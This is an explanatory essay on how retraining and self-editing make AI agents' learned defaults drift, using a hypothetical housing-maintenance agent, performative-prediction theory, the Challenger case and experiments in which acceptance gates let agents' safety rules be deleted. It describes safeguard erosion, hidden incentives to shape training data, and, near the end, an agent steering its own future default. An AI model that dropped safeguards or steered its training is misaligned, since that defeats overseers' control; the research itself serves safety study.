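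Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and optimal points lie close together when feedback is weak. The distance between them is at most 2Lε/γ, where L limits how fast the loss changes with the data. For the maintenance agent, this limit is 2b. With b = 0.01, the two points are at most 2 percentage points apart. With b = 0.9, the limit is 180 percentage points, which is too large to constrain the distance at all.

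Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues warn in *Performative Learning Theory* (2026) about extending a model to new people. In their worst case, the people in the sample make the model's predictions come true while the wider population makes them false. For example, staff who have worked with the agent for a year may confirm its default, while staff in a newly acquired building may object to it.

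### What survives strong feedback

Perdomo and colleagues' theorem covers only limited feedback. In *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, Hardt asks what happens when the model influences the data more than anything else does. He assumes that the average outcome for a case of type x is s(x) + b f(x), where f is the deployed predictor and s is the "stable signal", the part that doesn't depend on the model. The developers minimise squared error plus a penalty, δf(x)², on large predictions. Each retraining then gives

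fₜ₊₁(x) = (s(x) + b fₜ(x))/(1 + δ),

and the predictions converge to s(x)/(1 + δ − b) if b lies between −(1 + δ) and 1 + δ. Developers normally use such penalties, called regularisation, to prevent a model from fitting noise. Here, the penalty limits feedback, and a large enough δ controls feedback of any strength.

Setting δ equal to b makes the denominator 1, so the default converges to s. For the maintenance agent with b = 0.9, the first penalised retraining gives (2% + 0.9 × 3%)/1.9, or about 2.5%, and later rounds bring it down to 2%. The table shows how often the agent proceeds alone in each arrangement, ignoring sampling noise.

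| Feedback and training | After 1 round | After 5 | After 10 | After 20 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| b = 0.5, latest marks only | 3.5% | 4.0% | 4.0% | 4.0% | 4% |
| b = 0.9, latest marks only | 4.7% | 10.0% | 14.1% | 17.9% | 20% |
| b = 0.9, all marks kept | 3.9% | 5.3% | 6.1% | 7.0% | 20% |
| b = 0.9, penalty δ = 0.9 | 2.5% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2% |
| b = 1, latest marks only | 5.0% | 13.0% | 23.0% | 43.0% | 100% |

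The company has to know b to choose this penalty. Hardt suggests δ = 2b as an example that guarantees convergence, but that would bring the agent down to about 1.1%, roughly half of what staff would independently allow.

Hardt emphasises that retraining preserves the direction of the signal even when it distorts its size. Suppose staff would independently let the agent skip asking about 4% of tap repairs, 2% of radiator repairs and 0.1% of gas reports. With b = 0.9 for all three and no penalty, the agent ends up proceeding alone in 40%, 20% and 1% of cases. The order and the ratios are correct, but every figure is ten times too high. In Hardt's own example, where a click depends 90% on how a platform ranks an item and 10% on the item's quality, retraining eventually leads the platform to rank by quality, which is all it needs. An agent's default also depends on the level, because knowing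 that dripping taps are safer does little to help the agent decide whether to ask about a smell of gas.

If feedback is stronger for some types of request than for others, it can even change the order of how often the agent proceeds alone on each type, because each converges to s(x)/(1 − b(x)). Suppose staff have firm opinions about taps, so b is 0.5, but rarely see gas reports and mostly go along with the agent on them, so b is 0.95. If they would independently excuse 4% of tap repairs and 0.5% of gas reports, the agent eventually proceeds alone in 8% of tap repairs and 10% of gas reports. A penalty of δ = 0.95 restores the original order, with the agent proceeding alone in 2.8% of tap repairs and 0.5% of gas reports.

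Hardt's other remedy, which he calls normalisation, is to rescale the predictor to a fixed overall size after every round. For the maintenance agent, this would roughly mean setting a total allowance of unapproved bookings and letting retraining decide only how to divide it among types of request. Hardt proves that if the feedback is positive and equal for every type of request, however strong, the allocation converges to the proportions of the stable signal, unless it starts out exactly opposite to that signal. His proof for uneven feedback assumes that the feedback leaves the signal's direction unchanged, which isn't true in the tap and gas example. In either case, someone at the company has to set the allowance, because normalisation discards the information about the overall level, which retraining had distorted.

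These results are also hard to apply to a default because the "stable signal" is what people would do if the model's output were zero, and developers can choose what zero represents. Suppose they train the agent to predict the share of requests that do need a question. With s = 2% and b = 0.9, staff mark 8% of requests that way if the agent never asks, and more if it asks more. Without a penalty, the agent still ends up asking in 80% of cases. A penalty of 0.9 pulls that share towards zero, and the agent ends up asking in only 8% of cases. The penalty therefore makes the agent much less cautious here, although it made the agent more cautious in the other set-up.

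Hardt also shows that the retraining rule holds for the logarithm of the odds if people's log-odds respond to the model's log-odds and the developers use the standard loss for yes-or-no outcomes. With b = 0.9, feedback multiplies the log-odds of the signal by ten in the long run. Since log-odds of zero correspond to a probability of 50%, this pushes probabilities away from 50%. A signal of 2% becomes almost 0%, and a signal of 60% becomes 98%. So whether strong feedback makes an agent bolder or more cautious depends on how people respond, which the company would have to learn by observing them.

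### Measuring the feedback from two updates

Hardt offers a way to estimate b before the default has moved far. Subtracting one round's update from the next removes s, so each change in the default is b/(1 + δ) times the previous change. Without a penalty, the maintenance agent's share goes from 3% to 4.7% and then to 6.23%. The changes are 1.7 and 1.53 points, so b is 1.53/1.7, or 0.9. The signal s is 4.7% − 0.9 × 3%, or 2%, which puts the stable point at 20%. The company learns this while the agent still asks in about 94% of cases, and can intervene before the rest of the drift.

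The calculation is exact only if the shares are exact. If staff mark 1,000 requests per round, sampling noise gives the estimate of b a standard error of about 0.6, which makes it almost useless. With 100,000 per round, the standard error is 0.06, but the 95% range for b still runs from about 0.78 to 1.02, and the predicted stable point could be anywhere from 11% to 100%.

The estimate also assumes that s and b stay constant across both updates. Suppose b is only 0.5, and the company replaces its boilers between the two updates, which doubles s from 2% to 4%. The agent's share goes from 3% to 3.5% and then to 5.75%, so the ratio of the second change to the first is 4.5. The company would conclude it had a runaway loop, even though most of the change was warranted learning.

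Slow adaptation causes the opposite mistake. A distribution map has no memory, as Kehrenberg and colleagues note, so in it people respond to each model as if it were the first one deployed. Real staff form habits gradually. Suppose b is 0.9, but in each round staff move only a fifth of the way from what they were used to towards what the agent now does. The agent's share goes from 3% to 4.7% and then to only 5.0%. The estimate of b is then 0.18, which gives a predicted stable point of 5.1%. The true stable point is still 20%, but the agent takes longer to reach it. The test also can't detect drift that has finished, because an agent already at its stable point shows no changes to compare.

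A more reliable test would vary the agent's behaviour on purpose. For low-cost repairs, the company could randomly split buildings looked after by separate teams into two groups, and have the agent proceed alone in 3% of cases in one group and 10% in the other. If b is 0.9, the teams' marks should eventually differ by 6.3 percentage points. With 1,000 marked requests in each group, the standard error of b would be about 0.17. A boiler replacement that affected both groups equally wouldn't distort the estimate. The company would still have to wait for the teams to get used to the difference.

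### Agents that act over several steps

So far, the agent's behaviour has changed only how people mark requests. It can also change which requests arrive and what happens after each action. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2022) extends the theory to agents that act over many steps, where the deployed policy changes both the rewards and the probabilities of moving from one situation to another. A stable policy earns the most reward possible in the environment it produces, while an optimal policy earns the most when each policy is evaluated in the environment that it would produce.

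Their simplest example has one situation and two actions. If the agent takes the first action with probability θ, that action earns 1/2 − εθ and the second earns 1/2 + εθ. For the maintenance agent, the first action could be asking and the second proceeding alone, if questions prompt staff to update their notes and better notes improve unapproved bookings. Whenever the agent asks at all, proceeding earns more than asking, so retraining moves it towards never asking, where it earns 1/2 per request. An agent that asked a quarter of the time would earn 1/2 + ε/8, but retraining on current rewards can't keep it there, because the reward for asking doesn't include the benefit to later bookings.

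Mandal and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a stable policy if the developers add a large enough penalty on concentrated behaviour. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, and the penalty it requires can be very large. With 10 situations, a discount factor of 0.9 and sensitivities of only 0.01 for both rewards and transitions, the penalty weight must be nearly 2 million. *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (2024) adds surroundings that depend on their own past as well as on the current policy, which is closer to how staff form habits. According to *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025), all earlier methods aimed for stable policies, which can be worse than optimal ones. Convergence in this literature therefore usually means that the agent and its surroundings have stopped changing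 each other, and the policy at that point may be poor.

### When training rewards the shift

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike call these changes auto-induced shifts in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*. They can happen even if the agent doesn't benefit from them. But an incentive to cause such a shift can exist without affecting the agent's behaviour, until a change in the training method reveals it.

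Krueger and colleagues tested this with a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move. By cooperating, the agent loses half a point now and gains a full point in the next round. The developers want the agent to consider only the current round, so it should always defect. Simple learners almost always did. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the agents often learned to cooperate, although the reward had not changed. Learners that had recently cooperated had higher scores at the time of selection, so the method copied them.

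A housing company could do something similar by accident. Suppose it runs ten versions of the agent in ten buildings for several months and keeps the versions that best predict the staff's marks. If s is 6% and b is 0.9, a version at the stable point proceeds alone in 60% of cases and has a loss of 0.24, while one that always proceeds has a loss of 0.04. The company would therefore keep the version that had changed its staff the most. No version needs to aim at this, but the selection favours versions that influence their future data, so the loop no longer produces only drift.

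Avoiding selection between versions doesn't always prevent this. The researchers also tried Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, and set it to ignore future rewards. In three of the five runs they show, the agent still cooperated about 80–90% of the time. An agent that is cooperating now has usually just cooperated, so it tends to receive the benefit of its previous move while cooperating again. Q-learning then attributes that benefit to the current move.

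Their remedy, context swapping, rotates learners through separate copies of the environment, so each inherits the effects of another's behaviour. The company could move its ten versions between buildings every week. In the simple tests, swapping brought the unwanted behaviour down to near its original level, except in some runs with small populations and frequent selection, where agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time. In a simulated news recommender, where showing users a topic increased their interest in it, population-based training made the predictions more accurate but also changed users' interests faster and further, and context swapping did not stop this.

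## How authorised exceptions become routine

In most of the calculations so far, the maintenance agent takes no exceptional actions. But the unanimity rule permits some, and the system stores them with everything else. If the record leaves out the reasons for them, the default can move a long way even though every exception was justified.

### The simplest ratchet

The following simplified example leaves out most of what happens in a real system. Suppose the agent's default is now to ask every time, and its 30 unapproved bookings per 1,000 requests are all exceptional actions. Before each one, the agent looked something up, such as the heating replacement schedule, which reduced the risk of a mistake enough that booking was the better choice under every plausible model. The system stores the request and the booking, but not what the agent looked up.

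Let g be the share of requests in which all the models favour proceeding alone, and let d be how often the default proceeds alone. The agent proceeds alone in all of the g cases and in a share d of the rest. In total, it proceeds alone in a share

g + (1 − g)d = d + g(1 − d)

of requests, and this becomes the next default.

With g = 3% and a starting default of zero, the default after the first retraining is 3%. In the next round, the agent books alone in the 3% of cases where the models agree and in 3% of the others. That is 5.9% of all requests, which becomes the next default. After t rounds, the default is 1 − (1 − g)ᵗ. It passes half in the 23rd round, at 50.4%, and approaches 100%.

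This happens even without sampling drift, a reward, a filter or any mistaken exceptions. The share of requests that justify booking without asking is still 3%, so all the extra bookings fall in cases where the models disagree. Some of these bookings may be good, but the agent has no more evidence for them than when it always asked.

The models can also agree on asking, for example when a tenant smells gas. Once the default has begun to book alone, asking in such a case is itself an exceptional action, and it pulls the default back. If all the models favour asking in a share h of cases, the next default is g + (1 − g − h)d, and repeated retraining settles at

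d = g/(g + h).

With g = 3%, the limit is 75% when h = 1% and about 9% when h = 30%. If h is zero, nothing moves the default back.

The limit g/(g + h) is the share of bookings among the cases in which the models agree. In the long run, the split among clear requests therefore determines how the agent treats unclear ones. This would be reasonable if the two groups were alike, but the agent lacks information about the unclear requests that it had about the clear ones.

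The same loss of information can occur before the loop starts. If experienced caretakers book alone in 3% of cases, always for a good reason, an agent that imitates their records starts with a 3% default rate of booking alone, then adds its own exceptions. Mixing caretakers' cases into later records therefore limits the upward drift but doesn't eliminate it. The default rate settles at about 24% if caretakers' cases make up 10% of each new record, and at 5.8% if they make up half.

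### Recording the reason

The ratchet stops if the learner can distinguish the bookings that the models had authorised. It then learns to book in those cases and follow the old default in the others, so d doesn't change. A neural network may learn this distinction without help if the stored request shows the reason for the booking. But if the agent relied on a replacement schedule that the system didn't store, the request looks the same as one for which the agent never checked the schedule.

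Partial recognition only slows the process. If the learner recognises nine in ten authorised bookings, the default for the remaining requests passes one half in round 225 instead of round 23.

The company could also train only on the steps that the default governed, leaving out every case in which the models agreed. The share of bookings in that record is d, apart from sampling drift. To do this, the company would have to mark each step to show whether the models agreed. If it removes the authorised bookings but keeps the questions that every model favoured, the default drifts towards asking. With g = 3% and h = 30%, a default of 3% falls below 0.5% in five rounds.

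Marking only visible departures from the default isn't enough either. An agent with a default of 3% would have booked in some of the authorised cases anyway, and those bookings would stay in the record while the other authorised cases dropped out. This selection multiplies the odds of booking by 1/(1 − g), or about 1.03, in each round. A default that starts at 3% would then pass 50% in the 115th round.

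The table shows how often the agent proceeds alone by default in each arrangement, assuming g = 3%, a starting rate of zero and no sampling noise. Where the company keeps all records, the pool begins with one batch in which the agent always asked.

| Arrangement | After 1 round | After 10 | After 23 | After 100 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest record only, no reasons | 3.0% | 26.3% | 50.4% | 95.2% | 100% |
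| Same, models agree on asking in 1% of cases | 3.0% | 25.1% | 45.7% | 73.7% | 75% |
| Same, models agree on asking in 30% of cases | 3.0% | 8.9% | 9.1% | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| All records kept, no reasons | 1.5% | 5.9% | 8.0% | 11.9% | 100% |
| Latest record only, 9 in 10 authorised bookings recognised | 0.3% | 3.0% | 6.9% | 26.6% | 100% |
| Only steps the default governed | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

An agent trained only on those steps can still learn justified changes. If new boilers double g, the share of requests in which booking alone is clearly right, from 3% to 6%, the unanimity rule lets the agent book alone in 6% of cases. The default for unclear requests can stay the same. Storing the reason for each booking also lets someone check later whether it still applies.

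### Normalization of deviance

Organisations can also turn exceptions into routine. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger and its crew. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, her 1996 book on the launch decision popularised the term "normalization of deviance" for the process by which departures from a norm become ingrained in an organisation.

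Pairs of rubber O-rings sealed the joints of the space shuttle's booster rockets. The design didn't allow for hot gas eroding them, so the first erosion violated the specifications. Engineers analysed it, concluded that the joint could tolerate the damage, and let the shuttle fly. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), on the loss of a second shuttle, calls this first decision a turning point because it set a precedent. When erosion happened again, engineers took it as a sign that the joint was behaving as predicted. They added each worse case to an experience base that expanded like an "elastic waistband", then compared the next case with the enlarged base.

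In January 1985, a shuttle launched after three unusually cold nights, and hot gas eroded one O-ring and reached its backup. Engineers first saw this as a strong warning, but after analysis they downgraded it because the backup ring was undamaged and such cold seemed unlikely to return. They put off collecting data on cold temperatures, and on the eve of the fatal launch they had no test results showing how cold affected erosion.

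Vaughan describes in *System Effects* why the engineers' beliefs seemed sensible to them. After a flight with damage, the next usually had less or none, which suggested that the latest repair had worked. Unusual incidents looked like one-offs, and frequent ones came to look like normal operation. Every safe return strengthened the belief that the problem was no threat, and the shuttle had flown 24 times without a failure.

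Many of these exceptions had formal approval. According to Wikipedia's *Space Shuttle Challenger disaster*, the manager of the booster project issued launch constraints, which should have held up a flight, and waived them for six flights in a row. Vaughan reports that the official investigation found that the anomaly-tracking system let flights continue with no record of waivers or constraints. This part of the story is closest to the ratchet because the flights remained as evidence of what was acceptable while the record of the exceptions was missing.

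The Rogers Commission gives a different explanation in its *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident*. It blames a flawed decision process and incomplete information, and considers it highly unlikely that managers who knew all the facts would have launched. Vaughan replies that everyone at the agency knew about the O-rings and that the question was how they defined the risk. Staff had followed the rules and believed that this made the flight safe. Reviewers before each launch relied on the project engineers' own analysis and approved what the engineers had already accepted.

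Events after Challenger support her view. NASA began to record and track all anomalies, but its engineers still accepted foam strikes on the shuttle during launch. They classed these strikes as "in-family", meaning within past experience, and so gave them less attention. In 2003, a foam strike destroyed Columbia. Keeping records is therefore not enough if people use them only to check whether a new case resembles ones they accepted before.

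The two accounts aren't independent, however. *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* notes that Vaughan largely wrote the chapter of the Columbia report that compares the accidents. Both accounts also start from disasters, so they can't show how often an organisation accepts similar exceptions without harm.

### How far the comparison with an agent goes

In both the shuttle programme and the retraining loop, each decision helps to set the standard for later ones. A long series of acceptable steps can therefore end somewhere that nobody would have accepted at the start, even if nobody breaks a rule.

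NASA's engineers treated each safe return as evidence that the risk was acceptable. The agent, by contrast, is retrained on its past actions regardless of how they turned out, so it copies an exception that ended badly as readily as one that ended well. It would repeat the engineers' mistake only if the company filtered the training data by outcome, for example by keeping only bookings that drew no complaints.

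The exceptions at NASA were also different, because the erosion grew more serious over time and the engineers knew what was happening but never why. In the ratchet, each exception is correct, and the harm comes from copying it into cases where the reason for it doesn't apply. Schedules and budgets pushed NASA to keep flying, whereas the ratchet happens without any pressure. The ratchet is also easier to fix, because a company can remove authorised cases from a training record, while NASA couldn't make its engineers forget years of safe flights.

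Two recent works apply Vaughan's idea to the organisations that build or use AI, rather than to the AI systems themselves. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) identify four mechanisms in past disasters: pressure to produce, false assurance from earlier success, organisational structures that keep safety information from decision-makers, and weakening independent oversight. They argue that all four are present in leading AI laboratories, where each generation of systems that causes no catastrophe makes caution about the next seem less necessary. They chose their historical cases because they were well documented, and accept that such cases show how the process works but not how often it ends in failure.

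Willison (2025), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, quotes an essay by Johann Rehberger, who argues that companies increasingly let unreliable model output trigger consequential actions. Over time, they relax or skip human oversight because "it worked last time". The housing company could make this mistake while its agent's default drifted for a separate reason, which is that the agent imitates its own exceptions. Neither work gives evidence that a model's learned default drifts through such imitation.

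### When one safeguard hides the loss of another

A working backup can make the failure of another safeguard look harmless. Retro Report's *Lessons from the Challenger Tragedy* recounts that, before the disaster, each time gas got past the first O-ring in a shuttle booster joint, the second kept it from escaping, and NASA waived its requirements instead of stopping to redesign the joint.

In *Masked Erosion*, Liu and Long (2026) measured this effect in agents that edit their own harness, which consists of the prompts, notes and rules around a fixed model. The experiments don't test retraining, because the model's weights never changed, but the loop is similar. In each round, an acceptance gate runs the current version and an edited version on the same batch of tasks and keeps the edit if it does well enough. The accepted version becomes the standard for the next round, and the gate never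 compares new edits with the original.

In one of the team's two test environments, an assistant's notes held login details for several people, and the harm was acting through the wrong person's account. There were four written safeguards against this. One identified whose login each note contained, and the other three told the assistant to check the details against the user's own, to confirm the account after logging in, and never to act for anyone else. The team measured how often harm occurred with each of the 16 possible combinations of safeguards, and counted a combination as protected if harm occurred in at most 5% of the tasks designed to provoke it.

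With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash as the model, either of two safeguards alone was enough to protect the agent. Deleting one while the other still worked had almost no visible effect. So and colleagues call this a masked deletion. Deletions that left the agent protected caused new harm in 1.6% of the tasks that could provoke it, compared with 42.2% for deletions that left the agent unprotected. A typical batch of 40 tasks included about four that could provoke harm, and checking those four would reveal a masked deletion only about 6% of the time.

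The agent does lose "margin", the smallest number of further deletions that would leave it unprotected. The original harness had a margin of 2. A test of the agent's current behaviour can't measure margin, because it doesn't show what would happen if another safeguard failed.

So and colleagues ran 411 improvement loops under ten different gates. In 393 of them, the researchers proposed deleting one safeguard in each round to see whether the gate would allow it. In the other 18, a language model rewrote the text freely. The results therefore show what the gates allowed, not how often self-improving agents would try to drop a safeguard.

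#### Chance and real gains

In the login environment, deleting a safeguard barely changed how many ordinary tasks the agent completed. A "greedy" gate, which accepted any version that solved more tasks in the batch than its predecessor, accepted 48% of the proposed deletions. Over eight rounds, five of six loops lost their protection, and four of those five had no safeguard left. The apparent gains were mostly noise. On new tasks, the final versions solved 35.8%, while the original solved 40.0%. Comparing each version with the original on new tasks would have revealed the false gains, but not the lost safety margin.

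A stricter "paired" gate counted the tasks that each version solved and the other did not, and accepted the edit only if a difference that large between the two counts would rarely arise by chance. It accepted 4% of the deletions, and none of the 6 loops lost protection. However, it could also block a small improvement. It accepted an edit that raised success by 7.5 percentage points in only 8% of decisions, compared with 96% for the greedy gate. It accepted a larger improvement, of 27.5 points, in 91% of decisions. Deletions can still pass the paired gate by chance, and the team projects from the measured rates that the risk of losing protection is 19% by round 64 and 77% by round 200.

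Statistical strictness helps much less when a safeguard really does reduce task performance. The second environment simulated a service in which agents clear out old data and can cause harm by deleting data still in use. With a tight limit on the number of steps, the agent solved 30% of ordinary tasks with all four safeguards and 100% without them. The paired gate then correctly detected that removing safeguards improved performance, and 7 of 12 loops lost protection. When the agent had one more step, the safeguards barely reduced performance, and 2 of 12 loops lost protection.

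The researchers also varied how much a single safeguard, a rule to ask the data's owner first, lowered the success rate. When the rule lowered it by 0, 3, 8, 15 and 32 percentage points, the paired gate lost protection in 0, 0, 1, 6 and 4 of 6 loops, respectively. This is selection in the sense used earlier, because the process favours versions that ask less. The maintenance agent's questions have the same weakness, since their drawback appears in every batch and their benefit only in the rare case that would have gone wrong.

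Larger batches made this worse. Random error in a measured gain shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of tasks, so a larger test can detect smaller gains, including those from dropping a safeguard that lowers the score only slightly. When the safeguard lowered the score by 15 points, all six loops with 20-task batches kept their protection and all six with 40-task batches lost it. When it lowered the score by only 3 points, no loops lost protection with 40-task batches, but 5 of 6 did with 120-task batches. The evidence for the largest batches is weaker because they drew repeatedly on a pool of 60 tasks. Counting each task once would have reversed 4 of the 10 decisions to accept a deletion.

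So and colleagues fixed their predictions and analysis code before each round of experiments. Of 177 predictions, 113 held, 49 failed, 9 held in part, and 6 couldn't be scored. Only 7 of the 14 tests behind the main claims came out as predicted. Three others found a weaker effect than predicted, though in the right direction, two found a stronger one, and two found that a gate designed to detect harm worked less well than expected. An earlier prediction, that real gains would drive deletions in the login environment, failed to replicate, and the team then developed its explanation based on chance. The predictions about batch size all held, which makes that part of the account more convincing.

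#### Loss that appears only after a change

Large audits for harm prevented visible failures but did not prevent the loss of margin. The table compares four gates in the login environment, with six loops per gate. The last column shows how often the final versions caused harm when the researchers replaced the model with a weaker one, Qwen3-30B.

| The gate accepts an edit if the new version | Loops that lost protection | Average final margin | Harm under the weaker model |
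|---|---|---|---|
| solves more tasks | 5 of 6 | 0.33 | 48% |
| solves more tasks and passes a harm audit of 120 runs | 0 of 6 | 1.17 | 21% |
| solves more tasks and stays protected without any one safeguard | 0 of 6 | 1.33 | 4% |
| is better by a statistical test | 0 of 6 | 1.83 | 0.4% |

The weaker model, Qwen3-30B, relied mainly on the safeguard that named the owner of each login. A harness that had lost this rule could look safe with DeepSeek, which followed other rules just as well, and then fail when Qwen3-30B replaced it. The practical risk is hard to judge, because Qwen3-30B solved only about 5% of ordinary tasks and is an unlikely replacement. With two stronger models, the gap between the paired gate and the less strict gates was only 2.5 percentage points among versions that were still protected under DeepSeek.

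The team also ran GEPA, an existing tool for improving prompts, three times without modifying it. All three final prompts kept the safety rules word for word and caused no harm under DeepSeek. Under the weaker model, one caused harm in 2 of 40 runs and another in 5 of 40, compared with none of 80 for the original. Edits elsewhere had introduced instructions that conflicted with the rules, so preserving a safeguard's wording doesn't guarantee its effect. This example shows that the problem can occur, but there were too few runs to estimate how often.

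#### Two ways to keep the redundancy

One remedy was to freeze the safety text by undoing any edit to it before the gate tested the new version. In four loops where a language model could otherwise rewrite the harness freely, all the original safety text survived. These loops had the highest success rate of any free-rewriting group, 72.5% on new tasks. They caused no harm under DeepSeek and harm in 1.9% of runs under the weaker model. In the clean-up environment, freezing only the rule to ask the owner kept all six loops protected and reduced success by about 5 points. But someone has to know which text matters for safety. One of the four free-rewriting loops added a tip outside the frozen text that discouraged extra account checks.

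The other remedy is the third gate in the table. Before accepting an edit, it removes each remaining safeguard in turn and tests whether the agent stays protected without it. All six loops in the login environment stayed protected, and success on ordinary tasks was no lower than with the greedy gate. In the clean-up environment, where the safeguards were burdensome, the gate again protected every loop, but success was 35 points lower than with the greedy gate. The gate also tests whole safeguards, not their wording, and in all three loops where a language model rewrote the text freely, it let the model weaken the rule about checking login details against the user's own.

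## Why the unanimity rule does not restore a default that has moved

The acceptance gates in those experiments compared each edit only with the previous version. The unanimity rule has a similar weakness, because it compares each alternative only with the current default. Once retraining has moved the default, the agent protects the new default as firmly as it protected the old one.

### Three options and two models

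Suppose the maintenance agent can handle a certain kind of request in three ways. It can phone a member of staff before booking (A), book without asking (B), or send its question to a shared inbox, where staff give the same answers a day later (C). Two plausible models estimate how many minutes each option saves per request. In the first, most of these requests are simple, and in the second, more of them have a hidden problem.

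| Option | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| A: phone first | 5 | 5 |
| B: book without asking | 9 | 3 |
| C: ask through the inbox | 4 | 4 |

If A is the default, the agent never switches to B, because the second model ranks B below A, or to C, because both models rank C below A. Suppose the company then trains the agent on quickly closed requests until B becomes the default. The agent would return to A only if both models ranked A above B, but the first model ranks B higher. The agent therefore stays with B, although its models and its rule are the same as before.

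Staff then complain about bookings they didn't expect, and the company removes every case with a complaint from the next record. If the agent had sent a few questions to the inbox and made no calls, those questions may be nearly all that remains, and C becomes the default. The agent has now reached an option that both models rank below its original default, without taking any exceptional action.

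The rule permits a return from C to A, because A is better by a minute under both models, but the agent has to consider A first. If it lists its options by sampling from its own default, and that default gives phoning a probability of 1%, a list of five has only a 4.9% chance of including it. If the probability has fallen to zero, the agent never compares A with C. The company can prevent this by adding "phone first" to every list.

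The agent would then phone every time, as an exceptional action. If the company retrained the agent on all its actions, A would become the default again after one round, so in this case the ratchet would help the company. But if the company trained only on steps that the default governed, it would leave these calls out. C would remain the default, and the agent would fall back on it whenever A was missing from the list.

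Most defaults move gradually, and even a small move can be enough for the rule to prevent a full return. Suppose the agent books without asking in a share x of cases and phones in the rest. This default is worth 5 + 4x minutes under the first model and 5 − 2x under the second. At x = 1%, those values are 5.04 and 4.98. The default is then worth more than always phoning under the first model, so the rule no longer permits a full return to A. If the default mixes B with C, the rule permits a return only when C makes up more than 80% of the mixture.

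### Why keeping the status quo is usually safe

Economists have studied the same persistence in people. *A Canonical Model of Choice with Initial Endowments* (Masatlioglu and Ok, 2013) cites an experiment by Knetsch in which participants chose between two goods. About half of those who started with neither good chose the first, but around 90% of those who started with the first good kept it.

Behavioural economists usually explain such results by assuming that people's preferences change with what they own. Mandler (2004), in *Status quo maintenance reconsidered*, objects that this treats a person as a different agent whenever their possessions change, so nobody can judge whether a decision left them better or worse off. He suggests instead that preferences stay the same but are incomplete. This explanation fits the maintenance agent. Its models rank the three options the same way throughout,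 so we can say that the move from A to C was a loss.

In *The Rationality of Choice*, a chapter of *Economics without Preferences*, Mandler (2025) argues that people with incomplete preferences can protect themselves from harm by keeping the status quo unless someone offers them an unambiguously better option. If each option they accept beats the previous one under every model, the last must also beat the first, so an agent that starts at A and follows this policy can't trade its way down to C. Mandler's book also applies the policy to departures from "a customary decision", which fairly describes a learned default.

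Masatlioglu and Ok's model adds a way to choose among several acceptable options. The starting position rules some options out, and the person picks the remaining option with the highest utility. Under their stronger assumption about status quo bias, the remaining options are those that dominate the starting position on a set of criteria. Let the two models be the criteria, and let utility be the average of their scores, which is 5 for A, 6 for B and 4 for C. With no starting position, the agent chooses B. If it starts at A or B, it stays there. If it starts at C, it moves to A, because B is worse than C under the second model. The starting position therefore affects the agent's choice even when the agent leaves it.

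The psychology paper *Choices without preferences* separates evaluating options from implementing a choice when the evaluation is incomplete. It defends both conservative policies, which favour the status quo, and "coherently arbitrary" ones. An agent of the second kind might, for example, decide once to weigh the two models equally and then choose B from any starting point. A moved default would not affect its choice as long as it considered every option, but it would have given up the caution that the company wanted from the unanimity rule.

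### Money pumps

A money pump is a series of offers that leads someone to pay for something they could have kept for free. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) uses such series to argue that rational preferences must be complete. In his simplest case, the agent holds A and can swap it for B, then swap B for a "souring" of A, which is the same as A but worse in one respect. C is a souring of A because it gets the same answers a day later. The agent doesn't rank B below A or C below B, so if it considers each swap on its own, it may accept both and end up with C.

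An agent that follows the unanimity rule refuses the first swap. Gustafsson agrees that an agent with foresight should refuse, because accepting may lead to C and can't lead to anything it prefers to A. But he then constructs a series of four offers in which this kind of caution is expensive. An agent that holds A can swap it for a slightly soured A, then for a more soured A, then for B, and finally for a soured B. It reasons backwards:

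1. At the last offer, it might take the soured B, since it can't compare that with A.
2. To avoid this risk, it would take B at the third offer.
3. At the second offer, it would therefore be choosing between B and the more soured A, which it can't compare, so it might take the latter.
4. To avoid that, it accepts the slightly soured A immediately, although it could have kept A by refusing everything.

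This reasoning fails for an agent that always keeps the status quo when it can't compare two options. Such an agent knows it would refuse the last offer, so it has nothing to guard against and refuses the other three too. Gustafsson replies that a reliable habit isn't enough, because taking the soured B at the end still wouldn't be irrational. His objection is about what rationality requires, but a company mainly wants to know what its agent will do, and an agent that reliably follows the rule keeps A.

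Refusing to move can also keep the agent from an option better than A. Suppose that an improved phone service, worth 6 minutes under both models, is open only to an agent that has first moved to B. An agent that judges each step alone never moves to B, so it never reaches the service. If it considers the whole plan, and expects the service to be available with probability q, the plan is worth 9 − 3q minutes under the first model and 3 + 3q under the second, which beats A under both when q is above two thirds. The agent must then keep following the plan when it reaches B. If it treated B as its new default, it would refuse the improved service, because the service is worth 3 minutes less than B under the first model.

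The agent may also depart from its default more often if it considers several changes together. Booking without asking gains 4 minutes under the first model and loses 2 under the second. If a change to another type of request did the reverse, the unanimity rule would reject each change alone but accept the pair, which gains 2 minutes under both models. An agent that committed itself to enough of these combined changes would come to behave as if it had one complete ranking.

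### When the status quo moves by itself

All these arguments are about changes the agent chooses, but retraining changes its default without giving it a chance to refuse. It is as if someone had swapped the goods in Knetsch's experiment overnight, and the participants then held on to whatever they found in the morning. The protection Mandler describes still works, but only relative to the current default. An agent with C as its default won't choose anything worse than C, but this doesn't help it recover what it lost when retraining moved its default from A.

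Drift also doesn't show that the agent's preferences are irrational. Gustafsson requires the victim of a money pump to know the whole series of offers in advance, because losing to someone who knows more needn't be a sign of irrationality. The maintenance agent usually doesn't know how the company will filter its record, and no one is exploiting it.

An agent that did know could protect its default by making extra phone calls so that the next record contained more of them. But it would then be choosing actions for their effect on its own future default, which is steering. A company that wants to prevent drift without encouraging steering has to build the protection into the training process.

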